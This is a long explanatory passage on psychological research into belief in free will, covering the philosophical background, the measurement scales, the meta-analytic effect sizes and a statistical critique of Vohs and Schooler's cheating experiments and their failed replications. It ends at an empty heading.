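# How belief in free will affects people's decisions and how they judge themselves

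## Why might believing in free will change what a person does?

Belief in free will is the belief that people choose and control their actions and are responsible for them. Most people hold it in every country where researchers have asked. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether it is true. Psychologists took up the subject much later, and they mostly study how the belief affects the people who hold it. In a typical experiment, some volunteers read a short passage in which a scientist calls free will an illusion, while others read about something unrelated. The researchers compare how the two groups behave.

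In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more on an arithmetic test after reading a passage that argued against free will. Other researchers soon reported that weakening the belief also led to less helping, more aggression and weaker self-control. The evidence has since become much less clear. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) describes failed replications and a 2021 meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies. Genschow's group found that experimenters can change people's belief in free will, but found little evidence that behaviour changes as a result.

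### Free will, determinism and the people who doubt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) defines free will as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Philosophers disagree about what this control is. Some think it depends on having a choice, so a woman deciding between two candidates votes freely only if she could vote for either. Others think she acts freely if she is truly the source of what she does, as when she picks up a cup of coffee and the movement comes from her in a way that her heartbeat does not.

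Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) lays out how it threatens two pictures of free will. If acting freely requires more than one possible future, nobody acts freely in a deterministic world. If a free act must begin in the person, determinism also rules it out, because conditions sufficient for every act existed before the person was born. Anyone who accepts either argument is an incompatibilist, someone who holds that free will cannot exist if determinism is true.

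Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this view in the seventeenth century, arguing that a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he has the will to do. Determinism does not prevent people from wanting things or from getting them, so Hobbes saw no conflict. His version is too simple, because someone with severe hallucinations may do exactly what she wants with nothing in her way, and few would call her free. Later compatibilists have repaired the view in different ways, some by arguing that a determined person can still do otherwise, others by denying that responsibility requires it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 59% accepted compatibilism or leaned towards it. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that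 determinism is therefore false, and 11% thought there is no free will.

That last group comes close to free will scepticism, the view that people lack the free will needed to deserve blame or praise. Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom, in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, link this view to what they call basic desert. A person deserves blame in this sense simply because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. Some sceptics argue from determinism. Most now argue that chance would give people no more control than determinism does, so their case doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

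According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), many sceptics about free will still think it proper to ask a wrongdoer for her reasons, to demand an apology, or to take charge of one's own life. Sceptics need not be fatalists either. Fatalists believe that what will happen is fixed whatever one decides or does, whereas a determinist can say that decisions are among the causes of what happens. A student who reads that free will is an illusion could come away with any of these ideas, and not all of them would give her the same reason to behave differently.

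Many early modern philosophers assumed, partly for a theological reason, that people needed to believe in free will in order to be moral. They thought that because vice often benefits people in this life, people need the prospect of a final judgement to be virtuous, and a just God could not judge creatures without free will. Critics of free will scepticism still fear that giving up the belief would spread antisocial conduct, while optimistic sceptics deny it. Experiments can provide evidence about this disagreement, but not about whether free will exists, because they change only what volunteers believe and not whatever freedom they have.

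### What people think they would be losing

The effect of the message presumably depends on what the reader thinks free will is. Lam and Yeung reviewed 36 studies of how people understand free will, published between 2008 and 2020, with 10,176 participants. They concluded that ordinary people think of free will as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. In one of these studies, Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked 180 American undergraduates to explain in their own words what having free will means. About 65% mentioned choice, 33% mentioned fulfilling one's desires and 29% mentioned the absence of internal or external constraints.

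Metaphysical beliefs play a smaller and more confused part. In a survey of 900 Americans and 900 Singaporeans, large majorities (86% and 92%) agreed with both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will, although the two contradict each other. Most also thought that free will requires an immaterial soul. But in another set of studies, a soul mattered to people only because they thought it helps with making conscious decisions. People are much less bothered by prediction than by manipulation. In a small American study, 86% credited a person with free will when a brain-reading technology only predicted the person's choice, compared with 23% when it manipulated the choice.

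A passage about neurons and natural laws may miss what most readers mean by free will. When Monroe and Malle presented students with the neuroscientists' claim that free will is an illusion, 74% were unconvinced, most often because they felt sure that people can choose. These findings come from a narrow range of people. Lam and Yeung could identify the participants' country in 33 of 36 studies, and 29 of those used Americans. A third of all 36 used undergraduates.

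Lam and Yeung also distinguish belief in free will from similar ideas about control. Locus of control is a person's view of whether what happens to her depends mainly on her own actions or on luck, circumstance and other people. Self-efficacy is her confidence that she can do a particular thing, such as pass an exam or give up smoking. Belief in free will is more general, since it concerns whether people choose at all and can rightly be held responsible for their choices. For example, a woman who loses her job in a recession may firmly believe in free will, think she could not have saved the job, and feel sure she would do well in another.

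The sense of agency is the moment-to-moment feeling of causing one's own actions, rather than an opinion about free will. People who reject free will presumably still have this feeling. Patrick Haggard and colleagues found a way to measure it. Participants press a button, hear a tone 250 milliseconds later, and report when each event happened. They report the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the two seem closer together in time. When a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move involuntarily, the movement and the tone seem further apart than they were.

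### Thinking about one's own thinking

In *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (2012), Chris Frith, a psychologist at University College London, looked to metacognition, or thinking about thinking, to explain how something as general as a belief in free will could affect what people do. In metacognition, a person monitors her own mental processes and uses what she notices to control them. For example, someone with a name on the tip of her tongue has noticed that she knows it, and she may then go through the alphabet, trying each letter in turn.

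Much metacognition is implicit, meaning quick, automatic and outside awareness. Explicit metacognition is thinking about one's own mental processes in a way that one can report and discuss with others. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated the two in a study of skilled typists. They secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors that the typists had not made. The typists' fingers slowed down after real errors, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Yet when asked, many typists took the blame for the inserted errors and were unaware of the corrected ones.

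### Frith's account

Frith starts from how little people know about the causes of what they do. His favourite example, in *Action, agency and responsibility* (2013), is an experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod. Volunteers moved a stylus about 20 centimetres to a target and could see a cursor but not their arm. On some trials the experimenters bent the cursor's path 10 degrees to the right, so the volunteers had to steer 10 degrees to the left to keep it straight, which they did without noticing. When the experimenters asked them to repeat the movement they had just made, they moved straight ahead.

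People have no better insight into their decisions. In another experiment, people tasted two jams, chose one, and then tasted it again while explaining their choice. Sometimes the experimenters gave them the jam they had rejected instead. More than half the time, people did not notice the switch and justified a choice they had not made. Frith concludes that people have poor access to the causes of their actions and do not realise it, so they explain themselves without hesitation.

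Frith thinks the explanations come mostly from other people. Children hear adults praise, blame and make excuses, and learn from this what an action is and who is responsible for it, an idea Frith credits to Epicurus. By about the age of five, they can tell a voluntary leg movement from a knee-jerk. Cultures also teach different lessons. According to ethnographic work Frith cites, the Mopan Maya of Central America punish accidents as they would deliberate acts, and hold a false statement against a speaker even if the speaker believed it. This shows that communities can judge actions by different rules. Frith also suggests that their members may experience their own actions differently, but he offers this as a hypothesis to test.

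The most important step here is the last one, from explanation to behaviour. Frith argues that because the inner signals are so faint, a new explanation of them can change how a person interprets them, and so what she does next. There is some direct evidence that explanations can change what people feel. When Myrthel Dogge and colleagues encouraged participants to see themselves as the cause of a tone, they reported their involuntary key presses and the tone as closer together in time. For behaviour, Frith relies on experiments in which people were told either that effort drains willpower or that it does not, and then performed accordingly. He acknowledges that the mechanism needs much more work.

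Frith then applies this to the students who cheated, and suggests two ways the message that free will is an illusion could lead to cheating. The first is that the message weakens a student's sense that her actions are her own doing, so cheating seems to her less deserving of punishment. People excuse one another in a similar way. In economic games, players pay to fine those who take from the group without contributing, but they don't fine a player who was only following written instructions, even though he costs them just as much. A student who comes to think that nobody acts freely might excuse herself for the same reason.

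The other possibility is that the message convinces the student she cannot resist temptation. She may believe that only deliberate control keeps her selfish nature in check. If she then comes to think she has no such control, she may conclude that she can't help cheating, even if she thinks it is just as wrong as before. Frith suspects that she is mistaken about her nature, since in many circumstances people's first impulse may well be to help. But the message would still work, because its effect depends on what she believes about her own mind, whether or not that belief is true.

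Frith's account is compatible with determinism. He argues that the feeling of responsibility could arise in a fully determined brain and would still hold groups together. In his 2017 lecture slides, *Metacognition, Social Cognition & Psychosis*, he wrote that "consensus can be more important than accuracy". But he does not think people are automatons. He reasons that if instruction and reflection can alter what people do, then people sometimes control their behaviour. By that reasoning, a message denying such control would be evidence for it if the message changed what people did.

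### Beliefs as instructions

Shea, Boldt, Frith and colleagues suggest in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* that human minds are open to this kind of influence because explicit metacognition serves to let people share what they know about their own minds. A single brain can weigh its own signals automatically, as many animals seem to do, but it cannot read the signals in another brain. If two hunters are to act together, it helps if one can tell the other that he is sure of what he saw.

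There is decent evidence that people benefit from telling each other about their own thinking. In one set of experiments, pairs of people tried to spot a faint visual signal and discussed their disagreements. Together they did better than the better partner did alone, and pairs that quickly settled on shared words for confidence gained most. The benefit disappears when one partner is much worse at the task. Shea and colleagues add that people also use such talk to teach mental strategies. For example, someone who runs out of animals to name can learn from others to go through farm animals, then pets. A culture's talk about free will might similarly teach self-control, as when a child is told "You could have stopped yourself."

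That extension to free will is speculative. Shea and colleagues say that the evidence for their hypothesis is limited, and the tests they propose concern joint tasks, mental load and animals. Even if they are right about confidence, it does not follow that reading one passage about free will changes how anybody behaves.

### What would count against it

If Frith is right, a message that weakens belief in free will should change behaviour by changing how responsible people feel or whether they believe they can resist temptation. Researchers therefore need a manipulation check, which tests whether the message changed belief in free will, and ideally they should also measure felt responsibility and belief in one's ability to resist temptation. The effect should also depend on what the reader believes about human nature. Readers who think people are selfish underneath should behave worse after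 the message, while those who think people are kind until they stop to calculate should behave no worse and might behave better.

This dependence on the reader makes the account hard to test. If a large experiment finds no average difference in cheating, a defender can reply that the cynics cheated more and the optimists cheated less, so the two effects cancelled out. That reply is fair only if the researchers measured these views beforehand and found the split. Otherwise, the account could fit almost any result.

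Some findings would still count against Frith's account. One is a clear change in belief, across many large studies, with no change in conduct among the people whose views should make them vulnerable. Another is a change in conduct with no change in belief, which would suggest that something else in the passage, such as its gloomy tone, was responsible. Frith could reply that people learn responsibility over a whole childhood and that a few paragraphs cannot undo it, but he has said that even a brief discussion can change behaviour. As evidence that this holds for free will as well as for willpower, he cited the cheating experiment in 2012 and a few other studies of anti-free-will messages a year later. If those results do not hold up, he still has evidence that introspection is poor, but much less reason to think that belief in free will matters.

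### Reading the numbers

Whether a result holds up is partly a statistical question. An effect size measures how big a difference is. The most common one, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individuals typically are from their group's average. If one group solves 10 problems on average, the other solves 12, and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* is 0.5. A similar measure, *g*, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.5 the groups overlap heavily. About 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

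Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when a difference at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. This does not mean that the effect is big or that the hypothesis has a 95% chance of being true.

With 30 people in each group, a difference must reach about half a standard deviation to count as significant, compared with 0.14 for groups of 400. If the true effect is 0.2, the small study will detect it only about one time in eight, and when it does, it will report an effect more than twice as large as the real one. If journals publish the one significant study and not the other seven, readers will see a strong effect where there is a weak one. This small-study bias can also make an effect appear where there is none.

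The remedy is replication, which can be direct or conceptual. In a direct replication, researchers repeat a study with the same methods, usually with more people. In a conceptual replication, they test the same idea in a different way, so a failure is harder to interpret, because either the idea or the new method could be at fault. Many researchers now also preregister their studies by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data, so that they cannot pick out the favorable results afterwards. Preregistration may have made a difference in Lam and Yeung's own collection. Among the studies of lay beliefs that reported significance tests, 15 of the 24 without preregistration found mostly or entirely significant results, compared with 3 of the 7 with it.

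## How do researchers measure and change belief in free will, and how far does it move?

Researchers have difficulty measuring or changing belief in free will on its own, because people connect it with other ideas, such as fate and the soul. A poor questionnaire can miss a real change or show one that didn't happen, and a message meant to change belief in free will can also change other beliefs.

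### Questionnaires that set free will against determinism

Early questionnaires treated belief in free will and belief in determinism as opposite ends of a single scale. In 1982, Viney and colleagues began a seven-item questionnaire by telling respondents that determinism denies free will, then asked them to place themselves somewhere between "I believe strongly in free will" and "I believe strongly in determinism".

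Rakos, Laurene and colleagues (2008), in *Belief in Free Will*, also placed people on a single line from determinism to free will, but hid the purpose of the questions. Their Free Will and Determinism Scale has 22 items, such as "I am in charge of the decisions I make" and "Free will is a basic part of human nature", which they mixed with questions about punishment and genes without mentioning the philosophical debate. Totals can range from 22 (most deterministic) to 110. The 76 high school students and 85 college students both averaged about 87, roughly three-quarters of the way up the range, whereas people who took Viney's scale had averaged only a little above the middle.

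Rakos and colleagues suggest that people believe in free will less firmly when their attention has just been drawn to the arguments against it. The comparison is weak because the two groups answered different questions. But it is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which people rate their belief in free will shortly after someone has argued against it.

The bigger problem with putting free will and determinism at opposite ends of one scale, as Viney's does, is that it leaves no place for compatibilists who think their choices are both determined and free. If a woman came to accept determinism by reading about neuroscience, her score would move away from free will even if she believed in it as much as before. Rakos's scale has a similar problem with religion. It counts agreement with items such as "My decisions are influenced by a higher power" against free will, so a devout person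 who thinks God gave people free will can score as a doubter.

### Questionnaires that keep the two apart

In 2011, Delroy Paulhus and Jasmine Carey published the Free Will and Determinism Plus scale (FAD-Plus), which measures belief in free will and belief in determinism separately. It is the scale researchers use most, according to Goto (2021), *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Two Japanese-Translated Scales*. Respondents rate 27 statements, which are divided into four subscales. The first measures belief in free will ("People have complete free will"). The second, scientific determinism, measures the belief that natural causes govern what people do. The third, fatalistic determinism, measures belief in destiny ("Whether people like it or not, mysterious forces seem to move their lives"). The fourth, unpredictability, is about chance.

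Paulhus and Carey found that people's scores for belief in free will were almost unrelated to their scores for belief in scientific determinism. They could not have found this with a single scale running from one belief to the other, because a high score for one would be a low score for the other.

The FAD-Plus also has faults. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2014) point out in *The free will inventory* that three of the seven free will items are really about responsibility, such as "Criminals are totally responsible for the bad things they do", so someone who became more lenient towards criminals would seem to have lost some belief in free will. They also object that the scientific determinism items describe the influence of genes and upbringing. One such item, quoted in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, is "Your genes determine your future". A philosopher sure that determinism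 is true could reject that statement, because the past includes much more than genes.

The scale has also had problems in translation. Researchers testing a French version, described in *What Do You Believe In?*, had to remove six items before the answers fit the four subscales well.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues built the Free Will Inventory to avoid these problems. Their team included both philosophers and psychologists so that no single theory would shape the questions. They tested statements on four samples of 232 to 321 Americans and kept those whose answers correlated. The main part has 15 statements rated from 1 to 7, five each on free will, determinism and dualism, the view that the mind or soul is something other than the body. The free will items include "People always have the ability to do otherwise". According to one determinism item, a supercomputer that knew everything about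 the universe today could know the whole future. The dualism items include "Each person has a non-physical essence that makes that person unique".

In two of the four rounds of work on the inventory, people answered statements about fate and determinism in much the same way, and the team eventually dropped the ones about fate. So many people agreed with the first free will items that the team added words like "always" and "completely" to draw out some disagreement. In a final sample of 330 people, belief in free will was unrelated to belief in determinism, but people who believed more strongly in free will also tended to be dualists (a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

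This does not mean that most people are compatibilists. In the same research, 79% agreed that free will means being able to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice were the same, which determinism rules out. People's beliefs about free will and determinism may be unrelated simply because they have never compared the two.

### The messages

In most experiments, researchers use one of two messages that Vohs and Schooler introduced in 2008. The first is a page from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a 1994 book by Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA. On this page, Crick argues that free will is an illusion. The comparison group reads a passage from the same book that does not mention free will, so both groups read the same eminent scientist.

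The second message consists of 15 statements that participants read and think about one at a time. The method comes from the psychologist Emmett Velten, who used it in 1968 to put people in a particular mood. Depending on the group, the statements deny free will, affirm it or have nothing to do with it. Some researchers combine a text with statements, and others show videos.

Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, noticed that the usual messages combine many challenges to free will. Readers are told that physical causes determine what they do, that they are only biological machines, that others could predict their choices and that their conscious thoughts make no difference. To find out which challenges matter, the researchers wrote narrower messages. One pair of news articles described the same brain-scanning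 study under two headlines, "Neuroscientists Discover Free Will Is an Illusion" and "Neuroscientists Discover How Free Will Works". In a pilot study, people who read the first article believed in free will less than those who read the second, but in later studies the articles usually made no significant difference.

The group then tried a blunter text, based on a *USA Today* essay in which the biologist Jerry Coyne tells readers that they have no real choices. In the study, 223 Americans read either this text or one of the two news articles, then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with the statement "I have free will". Average agreement was 84 after the favourable article, 74 after the unfavourable one and 63 after the Coyne text, so even the last group leaned towards believing they had free will on average.

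### How far the belief moves

In their meta-analysis, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues combined 145 experiments on healthy adults, 95 of them unpublished. They searched for work published between 2008 and July 2019 and asked researchers for unpublished data through mailing lists and Twitter. To estimate how much the messages changed people's beliefs, they used only questionnaires that measure free will and determinism separately, which meant leaving out results from Rakos's scale.

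On average, the messages lowered belief in free will by *g* = 0.29 (119 experiments, margin of error 0.22 to 0.35) and raised belief in determinism by *g* = 0.17 (53 experiments, margin of error 0.09 to 0.24). There is little doubt that people answer the questionnaires differently after an anti-free-will message.

The difference is small, though. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of 0.29 standard deviations means the curves overlap by about 88%. About 61% of the comparison group would then score above the average of the group that read the message, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

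The experiments averaged about 90 people per group, and with groups that size researchers would detect a true difference of 0.29 only about half the time. So if a single experiment finds no statistically significant change in belief, that is weak evidence that the message did nothing.

### What makes a message stronger

The results of individual experiments vary widely around the average, and chance does not explain most of that variation. Genschow's group therefore compared experiments of different types. The table shows how far belief in free will fell for each type.

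| Type of experiment | Fall in belief (*g*) | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.18 | 58 |
| Statements alone | 0.29 | 35 |
| Video | 0.41 | 12 |
| Text and statements together | 0.79 | 8 |
| Participants only read or watched the message | 0.22 | 33 |
| Participants reported on it at the end of the session | 0.14 | 32 |
| Participants summarised or rewrote it at once | 0.46 | 44 |
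| Comparison with a neutral message | 0.18 | 72 |
| Comparison with a pro-free-will message | 0.42 | 64 |
| Belief measured straight after the message | 0.38 | 51 |
| Belief measured after another task | 0.21 | 49 |
| Published | 0.51 | 26 |
| Unpublished | 0.23 | 93 |

A text followed by statements was the most effective method, but this figure may overstate its effect. All the experiments that used this combination, and all those that used videos, compared an anti-free-will message with a pro-free-will one, so the gap between the groups may include a rise in belief in the second group as well as a fall in the first. When Genschow's group looked only at experiments with a pro-free-will comparison, text and statements together still did better than statements alone, though the overall difference between types of message became borderline significant.

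The advantage of summarising held up better. Many experiments with an immediate summary also used a pro-free-will comparison, but the advantage remained after Genschow's group accounted for this. The advantage makes sense because people remember material better when they put it into their own words. Promising to summarise it later did not help.

Among experiments that used only statements, Genschow's group also found a larger gap in belief when the comparison group read statements supporting free will. They conclude that researchers can raise belief in free will as well as lower it, which many psychologists had doubted because most people already believe in it strongly.

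The effect also seems to fade within a session. Belief had fallen by 0.38 when researchers measured it straight away, but by only 0.21 when participants did another task first, usually the one the researchers were mainly interested in. These figures come from different experiments, not from the same people measured twice. But if the fading is real, some participants may have largely recovered their belief by the time researchers looked for a change in behaviour.

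Published experiments report more than twice the effect that unpublished ones do, a worrying gap that we would expect if researchers tended not to publish failed experiments. The unpublished experiments were no worse on anything Genschow's group could measure. They had slightly more people in each group (96 on average, against 85) and used a validated questionnaire more often. On their own, the unpublished experiments still show a clear fall in belief in free will, so publication bias cannot explain the whole effect. The evidence for a rise in belief in determinism is less certain, because the rise disappeared under one of the two statistical corrections for bias.

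### Have people changed their minds?

Someone who has just read that free will is an illusion, and then gets a questionnaire about free will, can easily guess what the researcher is looking for. If she answers accordingly, which is called a demand effect, her belief may not have changed at all. Demand effects and a real change in belief that fades would explain equally well why effects are larger when belief is measured immediately.

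However, one experiment by Schooler and colleagues suggests that the Crick passage doesn't work merely because people want to please the researcher. They gave 414 people either that passage or a neutral one. Half believed the reading and the later questions were part of one study, and half believed they were two unrelated studies. The passage lowered belief in free will only among those who thought the studies were separate. If people were merely trying to please the researcher, it should have worked better when the connection was obvious. Schooler and colleagues suggest that people resist a message when they can see that someone is trying to influence them.

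One team of psychologists tried to avoid this problem by giving people an experience instead of an argument. In two preregistered studies, 599 people played an online video game without being told anything about free will. They drove a courier's car and picked up parcels at forks in the road. One group chose freely between left and right. For another group, invisible walls blocked one of the roads at each fork. For the last group, the car followed a fixed route whatever keys they pressed.

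In the first study, players who had lost control were less inclined to agree with statements such as "Ertans always have free will". In the second, 450 new players played the same game and then completed the ordinary Free Will Inventory, which is about people in general. This time the three groups' scores did not differ, and the data were nearly 40 times more likely if the game had no effect than if it had one. Yet the players without a choice had felt less in control and less responsible while they played.

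The team suspects that the older messages worked largely through a demand effect, since their effect vanished once the arguments were removed. That is possible, but the game may also have been a poor test of the idea. Spending five minutes of a game in a broken car on a distant planet gives players little reason to doubt that people on Earth have free will. The study does show that people can feel they have lost control without changing their beliefs about free will.

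### Other beliefs move too

Even if people do change their minds, they may change them about more than free will. In the experiments that used the Free Will Inventory, the messages reduced belief in dualism by 0.29 and belief in free will by 0.25, and increased belief in determinism by 0.11. On the FAD scales, belief in free will fell by 0.12, while belief in scientific determinism rose by 0.40 and belief in fatalism by 0.13. Belief in unpredictability did not change.

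This is not surprising, because Crick tells readers that they are nerve cells as well as that they lack free will, and some may be more affected by the idea that they have no soul. In another experiment by Schooler and colleagues, with 314 people, those who read Crick also reported less self-control and believed less strongly that what happened to them depended on their own actions.

This makes any later effect hard to interpret. Suppose students cheat more after reading the passage. They may have decided that nobody is responsible for anything, as Frith's account would suggest. But they may instead have become more fatalistic and stopped seeing the point of effort, or lost some of their faith in a soul that will have to answer for what they do. Some might simply be confused. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, a later study of helping, supports this concern, since it found that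 belief in dualism was a better predictor of helping than belief in free will. The side effects could also hide a real influence, if changes in different beliefs push behaviour in opposite directions.

A message that changed only belief in free will would solve this problem. In the study with the slider, Coyne's essay lowered scores on the free will part of the inventory without changing scores for determinism or dualism. When Schooler and colleagues used the essay again, however, with 184 people and then with 800, it changed answers on the slider but none of the scores on the inventory. Their other narrow messages did little better, so researchers still depend mostly on broad messages such as Crick's.

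## Do people cheat more after being told that free will is an illusion?

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) opens with Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that people take refuge in determinism when they need an excuse. Vohs and Schooler thought that nobody had yet tested this idea by experiment. Their two experiments seemed to support Sartre, and they worried that the public might need protection from arguments against free will. The paper became one of the most widely cited in its field, and several teams have since tried to repeat its results.

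### Answers that appeared on the screen

In the first experiment, 30 undergraduates came to the laboratory one at a time. Some read the page on which Francis Crick calls free will an illusion, and the others read a page about consciousness from the same book. After filling in questionnaires about free will and their mood, they had to do 20 sums in their heads, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4.

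The experimenter told participants that a fault in the program would make the answer to each sum appear while they were still working on it, unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenter added that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but that they should try to solve the sums honestly. In fact there was no fault, and the computer recorded every press.

Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear for an average of 14.00 of the 20 sums, compared with 9.67 for the others. Their belief in free will was also weaker (13.6 against 16.8 on the questionnaire), and across all 30 students, those with weaker belief tended to let more answers appear (a correlation of −0.53). Once Vohs and Schooler took each student's belief into account, it no longer mattered which page the student had read. We would expect this if the passage increased cheating by weakening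 belief in free will, although something else associated with weak belief could produce the same pattern.

This measure counted students as cheating when they did nothing, so a student who was tired, discouraged or slow to press the space bar looked the same as one who wanted the answers. Even in the comparison group, students left nearly half of the answers showing, and it is hard to believe that all of this was deliberate. Vohs and Schooler acknowledged that Crick's page may have made people passive rather than dishonest. They compared the students' behaviour to keeping the extra money when a shop assistant hands over too much change.

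The published statistics are also inconsistent. Vohs and Schooler report a *t* of 3.04 for the difference in cheating. This number is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much such a difference would vary by chance from one experiment to the next. Anyone can recompute it from the averages and standard deviations in the paper (4.17 for the readers of the anti-free-will page and 5.58 for the others), assuming 15 students in each group:

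- Standard error = √(4.17²/15 + 5.58²/15) = √(17.39/15 + 31.14/15) = √3.235 ≈ 1.80
- *t* = (14.00 − 9.67)/1.80 = 4.33/1.80 ≈ 2.41

Unequal group sizes would not explain the gap, because no split of the 30 students gives a *t* above about 2.44. The same calculation for the belief scores gives 3.29, almost exactly the 3.28 that Vohs and Schooler report. One of the printed figures for cheating is therefore probably wrong, perhaps because of a typo.

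If the averages and standard deviations are right, the result is still significant, since the threshold for 30 students is a *t* of only 2.05. But it is much weaker than it looked, because a difference this large would turn up roughly one time in 40 if the passage had no effect, rather than one time in 200. Results that only just reach significance often fail to replicate. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 136)* (2018), a blog post that reviews the experiment, estimates that results of about this strength in Vohs's publications would replicate only about a third of the time.

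### The shredded answer sheets

Vohs and Schooler designed their second experiment so that students had to actively do something wrong to cheat. They recruited 122 undergraduates and could use the data from 119. Most came in groups of two to five and worked in separate booths. Each student read 15 statements and thought about each one for a minute, until a recorded voice told them to turn the page. Some students read statements against free will, such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". Others read statements in favour of it, such as "Avoiding temptation requires that I exert my free will", or neutral facts about subjects like sugar cane.

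The students then received 15 problems from practice papers for an American postgraduate entrance test, with the promise of a dollar for each one they solved. The experimenter looked at her phone and said she had to go to a meeting. She told them to work for up to 15 minutes, mark their own answers, take their money from an envelope of dollar coins and shred their answer sheets. Then she left the room.

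Two other groups could not cheat, because the experimenter marked their answers and paid them. One of these groups read the anti-free-will statements first, as a check on whether the statements made people better at solving problems. The average payments in the table are Replication Index's readings from the graph in the original paper.

| What the students read | Who marked the answers | Average payment |
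|---|---|---|
| Anti-free-will statements | The students | $10.50 |
| Pro-free-will statements | The students | $7.20 |
| Neutral statements | The students | $7.30 |
| Anti-free-will statements | The experimenter | $7.00 |
| Nothing | The experimenter | $7.50 |

Students who read the anti-free-will statements and then paid themselves took about $3 more than the other groups. They probably hadn't earned the extra money, because students who read the same statements and had their answers marked did no better than the rest. The other students who paid themselves took about what they would have received if someone else had marked their answers.

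This also explains why the pro-free-will statements did not affect cheating, although they raised belief in free will (23.09, against 20.04 after the neutral statements). If students weren't already cheating, a stronger belief could not make them more honest.

### Counting students and counting groups

The shredder made the students feel safe to cheat, but it also kept the researchers from knowing how many problems each of these students had solved. They did not know how much money each had taken either, only how many coins were missing from each group's envelope. They divided that number by the number of students in the group and used the average as each student's payment.

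Suppose, for example, that four students share an envelope. Three take the $7 they earned and the fourth takes $15, so the average is $9. If the researchers enter $9 for each student, they count one observation of the group as four, and it looks as if four people each overpaid themselves by $2 when only one person cheated.

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. It matters because a statistical test treats more observations as stronger evidence. Replacing four different payments with four copies of their average also hides the variation between people, so the data look more consistent than they are.

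In the journal, Vohs and Schooler reported highly significant differences between the five conditions, F(4,114) = 5.68. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation inside them, and a larger value is stronger evidence that the conditions really differ. The 114 is the number of observations minus the number of conditions, so the researchers had counted each of the 119 students as a separate observation.

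Vohs and Schooler's manuscript of *The Value of Believing in Free Will* on the website of Vohs's university instead gives F(4,67) = 2.30, with a *p* of .068, just short of significance. Those degrees of freedom imply 72 observations, presumably the 46 students whom the experimenter paid plus 26 group averages for the 73 who paid themselves.

Vohs and Schooler's main prediction held up better. They expected the students who read anti-free-will statements and paid themselves to take more than everyone else. In the manuscript, this comparison is still significant, although its *t* has fallen from 4.48 to 2.68 (*p* = .01). Vohs and Schooler call it a planned comparison, and it follows directly from their hypothesis. Researchers may test such a comparison even when the five conditions do not differ significantly overall, as long as they chose it in advance.

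But the 26 groups were split across three conditions, with only about nine envelopes in each, so the main result depends on about nine numbers. Cheating does seem to have been fairly common. If nobody took more than the $15 that a perfect score would earn, about ten of the 24 or so students in that condition must have cheated to bring the average up to $10.50.

Vohs and Schooler do not explain in the manuscript why the figures changed, and their correction is incomplete. They still report a correlation of −0.47 between belief in free will and payment, which they calculated by comparing each student's belief with her group's average payment while treating all 73 students as separate observations.

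### The first attempts to repeat the result

Rolf Zwaan, a psychologist in Rotterdam, repeated the first experiment as an exercise for his students, and at first thought it would probably work. He and his graduate student Lysanne Post recruited 150 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay (Zwaan, 2013, *The value of believing in free will*). They used the same two passages by Crick and the same sums.

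The anti-free-will passage changed neither belief nor behaviour. People who read it scored 25.90 for belief in free will, compared with 25.11 for the other participants, and left slightly fewer answers showing (4.53 compared with 5.97). The correlation between belief and cheating was close to zero, compared with −0.53 in the original study.

Some psychologists objected in the comments that nobody would believe in a programming fault on a website. About half of the participants said they had not believed it, but Zwaan answered that the passage had no effect on the other half either. He added that people had filled in the questionnaire about free will before they started the sums, so doubts about the fault could not explain why the passage had not changed their beliefs.

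Other commenters suspected that online participants were distracted or had taken part in too many similar experiments. In a second post, Zwaan reported that 73% of his participants had described their surroundings as quiet and free of distractions, and that they had read the passages at a normal speed. He still found no effect when he looked only at people who had not guessed the experiment was about honesty.

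He could not examine one difference. Vohs told him that the original students had attended the University of Utah and that about half were active in the Mormon Church, which the published paper does not mention. Free will matters in Mormon teaching, so these students may have found Crick's argument more disturbing than most people would. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result is much less general than the title of the 2008 paper suggests.

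Zwaan then tried again with 60 people in a laboratory, where an experimenter could explain the supposed fault in person. Those who had read the anti-free-will passage left an average of 3.77 answers showing, compared with 2.93 for the others. The difference of 0.23 standard deviations was in the predicted direction but far from statistically significant. The online experiment had produced a difference of the same size in the opposite direction. In both experiments people left far fewer answers showing than the Utah students had. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original study, rejected Zwaan's paper. Vohs and Schooler were among the reviewers.

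### The original authors try again

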